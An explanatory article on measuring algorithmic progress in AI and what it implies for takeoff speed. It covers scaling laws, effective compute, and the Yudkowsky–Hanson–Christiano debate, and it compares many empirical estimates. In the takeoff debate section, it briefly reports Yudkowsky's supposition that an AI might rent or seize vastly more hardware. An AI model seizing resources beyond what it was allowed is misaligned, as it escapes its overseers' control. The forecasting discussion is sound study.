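# Algorithmic progress and the pace of AI takeoff

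## What are algorithmic progress and AI takeoff?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in methods and data that reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The two are connected because finding better algorithms is itself research. If AI systems become good at it, the algorithms they find would produce better AI systems, which may then find still better algorithms. Researchers disagree about how fast this cycle would run and how far it could go without more computer chips.

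### Inside a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially updates a model.

Developers usually begin with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

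Everything after that is post-training. Developers often continue the same procedure on a much smaller set of worked examples of the answers they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This needs no human grader when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits reinforcement learning with automatic grading for many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, but cautions that skill at checkable tasks does not necessarily bring the other skills that research requires.

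A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

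Developers can predict fairly well how much extra compute will reduce a model's error in pretraining, because the error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The formula for that curve is called a scaling law. Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the error that is still removable, so each further step requires ten times as much compute as the one before. The law covers only error at predicting text. Developers find it much harder to predict how much lowering that error will help a model prove a theorem or plan an experiment.

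### Effective compute

A scaling law holds for one set of algorithms and data, and the curve shifts when these improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this in its newsletter with a chart of capability against training compute, with compute on the horizontal axis. A better method shifts the line to the left. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result. A developer can use the gain to reach the same capability for less money or to train a more capable model on the same budget.

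Effective compute puts both sources of progress into one number:

**effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier**

Suppose a company trains a model this year with 5 times the compute of last year's model and with algorithms 3 times as efficient. Its effective compute is 5 × 3 = 15 times last year's, meaning that last year's algorithms would have needed 15 times last year's compute to match the new model. The factor of 3 may also be a product, say of one improvement worth 1.5 and another worth 2. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so we can use logarithms to split the advance between compute and algorithms. Here compute contributes 0.70 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and algorithms 0.48, so about three-fifths of the advance came from compute.

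The identity is convenient but somewhat fragile. The multiplier is meaningful only relative to a specified set of older algorithms. It also has to be the same for small and large runs, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification because some improvements help more at larger scale. Finally, the multiplier is undefined if no amount of compute would have let the older algorithms reach the new capability.

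The word "algorithmic" is loose because it also covers gains from better data, which Epoch AI's newsletter suggests probably make up most of the total. The newsletter puts the overall rate of progress at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

### Two yardsticks of capability

Evaluators can't measure a finished model's effective compute directly, but they can observe how well it performs, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, that benchmark can no longer measure further progress.

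The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that, Epoch AI notes, allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, treats the expected score as depending on the gap between them, and finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard if capable models do badly on it. These ratings depend on each other, but overlapping results make it possible to estimate both. If models A and B took the same easy benchmark, and B and C took the same hard one, the method can compare A with C.

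The index's units are arbitrary. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The AI company Anthropic has an internal version called the AECI.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, METR fits a curve of success rate against human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working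 time, and the system may finish in minutes.

Neither yardstick measures effective compute directly. A model's score can rise because the developer trained it with more compute, because the algorithms improved, or because the model spends more computation on each answer, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from scores, an analyst also needs each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and a statistical model that links compute to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates that rate in a separate step, after fitting the scores.

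### The takeoff debate

The argument for a takeoff is much older than these measurements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

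Good's premises don't specify how much each generation improves on the last or how long a generation takes. Most later disagreement is about those two quantities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected large improvements and short delays. He and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) follows the exchange to a live rematch in 2011. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared spending the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. With a constant investment, returns grow linearly, y = mt. With reinvestment, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is reinvesting. He expected such a loop either to peter out or to run away ("FOOM"), because a smooth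 rise at a human pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also expected sudden jumps from other causes, since an AI might rent or seize thousands of times more hardware, or cross a threshold like the one that seems to separate humans from chimpanzees.

A commenter under the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation implies no gap between slow and fast takeoff. This is mathematically correct. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by arguing that possible speeds cover an enormous range and that people can keep up in only a small part of it. The strength of this argument depends on how probability is distributed over that range, which he had no measurements of. He also wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory.

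In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as one about returns on reinvested thinking, and compared it to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron brings about. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Similarly, an AI would fizzle if its improvements yielded too little further improvement. A k just above one would look like ordinary economic growth, and a k far above one would be an explosion. The delay before new neutrons emerge matters as much as k does. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged promptly and k had been the same, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

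Hanson also expected fast change. Yudkowsky cites his prediction that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. But Hanson doubts a "local" explosion, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him describing as one small team finding a big innovation in AI software and racing ahead from tiny resources. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, written about a decade after the debate, Hanson argued that most of the value of research comes from many small advances, so no team is likely to find a single one large enough to leave the rest behind. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, since it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two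 in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed checking whether citations in machine learning concentrate on unusually few papers, as they should if the field advanced in unusually big lumps. The test is indirect, and he conceded in a later note that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field, in which case the pattern would look the same in every field.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out a position misleadingly called "slow takeoff". According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he defines it as world output doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. In *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts also cites, Nick Bostrom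 reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and "fast" for those that last minutes to days.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a somewhat worse one that already has large effects, including on AI research. In response to the chimpanzee comparison, he said that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will try to make their weaker systems as useful as possible. Yudkowsky rejects the economic test because he can imagine growth staying ordinary until an AI ends it. The disagreement matters because it affects how much warning people would have. In a gradual takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people can test slightly-below-human systems and involve governments, although no single actor controls the outcome.

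Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put numbers on the continuous view. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His method divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that the more capable AI needs, for which his best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The speed comes from the identity, with training compute split into its price and the budget:

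**effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent**

At half an order of magnitude a year, the gap takes eight years to cross. A more careful simulation of human investment alone gave about 12 years. When Davidson let AI take over a growing share of the research and of the wider economy, the estimate fell to 5 years. Sampling across his uncertainty about the inputs brought the median to about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. He guessed that superintelligence would follow less than a year later. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

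The model leaves out data as an input and ignores the delays in training and deploying new systems. Davidson widened his personal range to between 0.3 and 20 years to allow for the model's limits.

His simulation has AI speeding up software research, chip research and the economy in parallel, but these can advance at different rates. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Forethought also expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the necessary training data themselves. For a period, AI could therefore rapidly improve the algorithmic multiplier while training compute grows at its usual pace or hardly at all. If training compute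 stayed fixed, a tenfold increase in effective compute would require a tenfold increase in the multiplier, and the AI systems searching for those improvements would still need chips to test their ideas. If capability depends on both hardware and algorithms, what happens when AI speeds up only the algorithms?

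## How fast are algorithms improving?

Researchers usually estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI capability has risen, subtracting the part explained by growth in training compute, and crediting the remainder to better algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra capital and labour can't explain, which economists use as an estimate of technological progress. The remainder also includes errors in the other measurements, and the results vary a lot. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

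### Holding performance fixed

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image classification in 2020. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and used the performance of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as their target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that the compute required fell 44-fold, equivalent to effective compute doubling every 16 months.

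The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how long the required compute took to halve at several levels of accuracy. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%. Taken literally, the second figure means that the requirement falls by a factor of about 250,000 every year. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so any later model that gets there appears to need vastly less. An easy target makes the reduction in compute look small, because early models would have needed only a bit more to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore preferred to fit one formula to models at all levels of accuracy, and estimated a halving time of nine months.

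### A scaling law with a date in it

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 earlier papers. The method needs each model's publication date, number of parameters, number of training tokens, and loss on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. Loss is the model's average error per token when predicting the text, so lower is better. They had all of this data for 231 of the models, covering 2012 to 2023.

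A scaling law normally gives the loss as a function of the model's size and the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues added the date:

**L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀))**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date in years and Y₀ a reference year. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. A and B set how large these errors are, while α and β set how quickly they fall as N and D grow. The exponential factors, which are new, shrink both errors every year at rates p and q (simplified names for the paper's symbols), even if N and D stay the same.

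The fitted values then give halving times for the data and parameter requirements. Doubling the data multiplies the data error by 2^(−β), and t years of algorithmic progress multiply it by e^(−qt). The two factors are equal when t = (β/q) ln 2, so the data requirement halves in that time. The parameter requirement halves in (α/p) ln 2 years. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the reductions in the two requirements multiply and their rates add. If the data requirement halved every 12 months and the parameter requirement every 24, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

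Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. For each one, they left out a model, fitted the formula to the rest, checked how well it predicted the missing model, and repeated this across the dataset. Their preferred variant gives each test text its own A and B, and drops E because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely.

Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. A halving time of h months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so eight months corresponds to a factor of about 2.8. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 64 to 1.5 a year.

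The interval widened mainly because it now also covers uncertainty about the formula. The preprint's 5 to 14 months comes from the preferred variant alone. In the full text of the conference version, Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months (interval 3.3 to 11.3) for the preferred variant and 7.5 months (interval 1.7 to 22.5) when they pool many variants. They are sceptical of the very fast rates at the lower ends of these intervals.

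It is also hard to separate the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs in the data, because the two arrived together. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms brought a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed, but Ho and colleagues found no reduction of even 10,000-fold in their dataset. They note that such a reduction would be hard to observe, since early researchers probably never trained a language model with enough compute to provide the comparison. The study also covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made through post-training, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

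### When compute depends on the algorithms

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and can bias the result, because developers choose how much compute to use after learning how good their algorithms are.

Suppose that developers with better algorithms also tend to use more data, perhaps because good data engineering and good algorithms go together. The formula has no term for the quality of a developer's own algorithms, so the fit attributes their lower loss to the extra data. This makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress in data efficiency, q/β, too low. The bias is reversed if developers with better algorithms use less data. Whitfill gives the example of a company that only wants to release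 the leading model and can already do so with a modest dataset.

He thinks the direction of the bias is hard to know, but one piece of evidence is suggestive. Experimenters can estimate β by training models of different sizes with the same algorithms, which rules out this bias, and they get about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04, so if the experimental value is right, they overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

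The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate. If it held for the whole estimate, a halving time of eight months would become six years, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.8 times to about 1.12 times. Whitfill calls the factor a first-pass figure, since the experiments differ from the 2024 study in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

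Whitfill also simulated the problem using the study's real dates and dataset sizes, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ from one another. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

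### Using benchmark scores

Ho's next attempt avoids part of the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which he wrote with four co-authors, replaces the loss with the capability scores behind the ECI and relates them to compute with a straight line:

**C = k · log F + b**

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k without mixing in algorithmic progress, Ho and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

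Once they had k, they could calculate b for every model whose compute they knew. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to produce the same rise, log F would have to grow by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. So their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

This estimate rests on only twelve models, and it varies by model family. Using only LLaMA 2's slope gives 4 times a year, and using only LLaMA 3.1's gives 20. A smaller k means that added compute improves capability less, so more of the observed improvement must come from algorithms. Ho and his co-authors couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. When they also allowed for statistical error within each family, the range widened to 1 to 50 times a year.

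They also estimated k from all the models together, which lowered the rate to between 2.7 and 3.5 times a year, depending on whether they followed the most capable models or the most efficient ones. This uses far more data but brings back the bias they were trying to avoid. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from algorithms.

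The estimates of 6 and 2.8 times a year don't necessarily conflict. Post-training can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores, and the 2024 study excluded it. Benchmark scores can also overstate progress, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without improving it as much at real work.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly other developers can match an existing model. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, made such an estimate for the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability, whereas frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities nobody has reached before.

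Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress, since an analyst only needs each model's release date, score and training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires a counterfactual, such as how well the algorithms of 2023 would have done with the compute of 2025. Catch-up progress affects how quickly a capability spreads to developers with less compute, and how soon a regulatory threshold based on compute becomes outdated. Frontier progress is more directly relevant to takeoff, because it affects how far capabilities could advance if research sped up but compute growth didn't.

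Scher took model scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. He set thresholds on the index at 5, 10, 15 and so on. For each threshold, he listed the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up at that threshold. At the median slope, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. A weighted average that favors the thresholds he trusted most is 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, or a halving about every two months.

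The individual slopes vary widely, from 2 times a year at one threshold to about 30,000 times a year at another. Some of this variation is an artefact of which model happened to be released first. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its capability, not because algorithms had improved by an order of magnitude in a week.

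The method is also sensitive to mistakes in the compute estimates, because it selects the models that appear to have used the least compute. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year, largely because of wrong figures for a couple of models. One reader objected that the published result also depended heavily on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought this was a large change for two data points to cause. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

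Scher turned this into a forecast. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from a tenth of that figure to ten times it. The same reader's estimate was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher also expected the benchmarks in the index to change, so a fair check of the forecast needs scores from the 2025 version.

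### What counts as a saving

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, accounts for part of the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Scher thinks it is right to exclude this when measuring catch-up progress, because the stronger model already exists and later developers can use it. At the frontier, there is no stronger model to learn from. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation might allow later developers to reproduce its capabilities with much less compute, but it wouldn't allow another run of 10²⁵ FLOP to go beyond them.

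Ho and his co-authors left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason. Including these models lowered their estimate from 6 times a year to about 5, so distillation doesn't explain much of the difference between their figure and Scher's, at least in the data they had. But companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models probably remained in the main analysis.

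The compute a model uses while answering also complicates these estimates. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out about 7.5 months later and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. But it was a reasoning model, and it used so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run. The two models were about equally capable before post-training, so much of the newer one's lead probably came from reasoning at length. Scher argues that running costs matter little for catastrophic risk, citing a study in which successful cyberattacks with language models cost about $24 each. His critic replied that running costs do matter for the most economically useful tasks, which are still near the limit of what models can do.

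Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from the price of running models. They found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the eight-month halving time in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These figures are close, but Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to pretrain models, which needn't fall at the same rate as the price of running them.

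### Estimates from 2026

A single dataset best illustrates how much the answer depends on the question. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They modelled each score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as depending on training compute, release period and developer. Because they estimated an effect for each major developer, lasting differences between those companies should distort the trend less than in the 2024 study.

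One study found that progress shared across the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between its first period, centred on early 2023, and its last, centred on late 2024. Spread evenly over those roughly 19 months, that is a factor of about 3.5 per year. The progress may not have been even, because the fitted effect was already just as large in the middle period, around early 2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the implied gain was only about 2.2-fold and wasn't statistically distinguishable from no gain.

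The same data show much larger gains for a fixed target. The least compute any major developer used to reach a low score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These figures track the most efficient model at each date, so they include the best developers' private techniques and any peculiarities of individual models. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute for some large proprietary models, although their main conclusions held without them. They also excluded reasoning models.

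The estimates are easier to compare as yearly factors:

| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet at image classification | From 2012 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Error at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores at the frontier | To 2025 | 6× (1 to 50) |
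| Scher | Cheapest model at a fixed benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | About 3.5× |

Official summaries have been slow to reflect this spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. In October 2026, Tadepalli wrote in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

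Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that algorithms improve by a factor of about 10 a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says he might give a different number on another day. One of his checks compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From that improvement he derives a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

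The compute needed to match an existing model has probably been falling by more than a factor of ten a year recently. The evidence for frontier progress is weaker and suggests a lower rate, perhaps 3 to 10 times a year, and Whitfill's criticism means that even 3 could be too high. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods and data would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet Ho notes that the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

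## Where do the gains come from, and do they need large training runs?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 differ so much in measured efficiency despite having such similar algorithms. One is that developers now train on much better data. The other is that some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the measured gain grows whenever developers scale up, even without new inventions. Both could be true, but they have different implications for takeoff. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, AI systems might still be able to improve training data, but gains from scaling up would end when training runs stopped growing.

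### Testing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a separate paper from the price study, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold reduction in compute implied by Ho and colleagues' trend. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a modern model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The test model had only 3.6 million parameters.

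Most components made little difference. The largest gain, a multiplier of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each attention step instead of after it. AdamW, a training method that sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, gave 1.67 over the simpler method it replaced. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula a network applies to its intermediate values) gave 1.17. Schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training differed by less than 5%.

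The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four components restored to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate effects gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55 times for the modern version, but they measured only 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and that transformers replaced. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

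The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from scaling curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. Still, multiplying the gains that separate papers report is a risky way to estimate total progress.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that the innovations they didn't test add less than another factor of 10. Together, the tested and untested innovations account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

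### Two curves with different slopes

They next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The fits describe the error above a floor of 1.9, which they treat as unavoidable:

**LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

**Modern transformer: error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

C is training compute in FLOP. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. To find the compute multiplier, we set the two errors equal, solve for the LSTM's compute and divide by the transformer's:

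**multiplier ≈ 0.0000094 × C^0.388**

Here C is the transformer's compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the multiplier is about 15, so an LSTM would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the transformer. At 10²² FLOP, with the same algorithms, the multiplier is about 3,200. The exponent 0.388 is 0.093/0.067 − 1, so if the two slopes were equal, it would be zero and the multiplier would be the same at every budget. This is roughly true of the Retro Transformer, whose slope of 0.089 is close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The refinements since 2017 moved the curve a little without making it much steeper.

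The second scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only about 1.9 times larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. The difference hardly matters at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but it grows at larger sizes.

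In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the LSTM at 3,360-fold for 2023 compute budgets. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. That leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small improvements might account for it. The earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, which left a factor of only about 3 unexplained.

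I would not put much weight on how closely either total matches 22,000, which is also an extrapolation. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so both totals assume the curves hold over at least five further orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Most of the measured gain still depended on scale across these checks, but the size of the gain varied widely.

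### Progress compared with what?

In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency improves with the date. But the training compute of leading models was also growing over the same period, by about 4.2-fold a year in an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. On the curves above, that growth alone would raise the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM by more than 60% a year. An analyst would therefore find rapid algorithmic progress when comparing each year's transformer with an LSTM, but none when comparing it with the previous year's transformer.

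Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's earlier figures to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold along the path that training compute actually took, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even that slower growth came almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which the field can't make again.

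It is less clear how many other improvements depend on scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only with more compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. From published results, they estimate a multiplier of 20 to 50 for the transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, and about 1.7 each for two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding. They then tested several changes on two small models in the style of GPT-2:

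| Change | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The first two rows are forms of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate each token to earlier ones, that use fewer computing resources. Both made the smaller model less efficient and were close to neutral in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification. However, the gains they classify as compute-independent also changed with scale, shrinking in the larger model. The experiment covers only two sizes, one about twice the other, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. In the larger model, both forms of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's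 definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

Their results also differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues on whether gains multiply. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention together gave a gain of 1.80 in the larger model, close to the 1.92 obtained by multiplying their individual gains.

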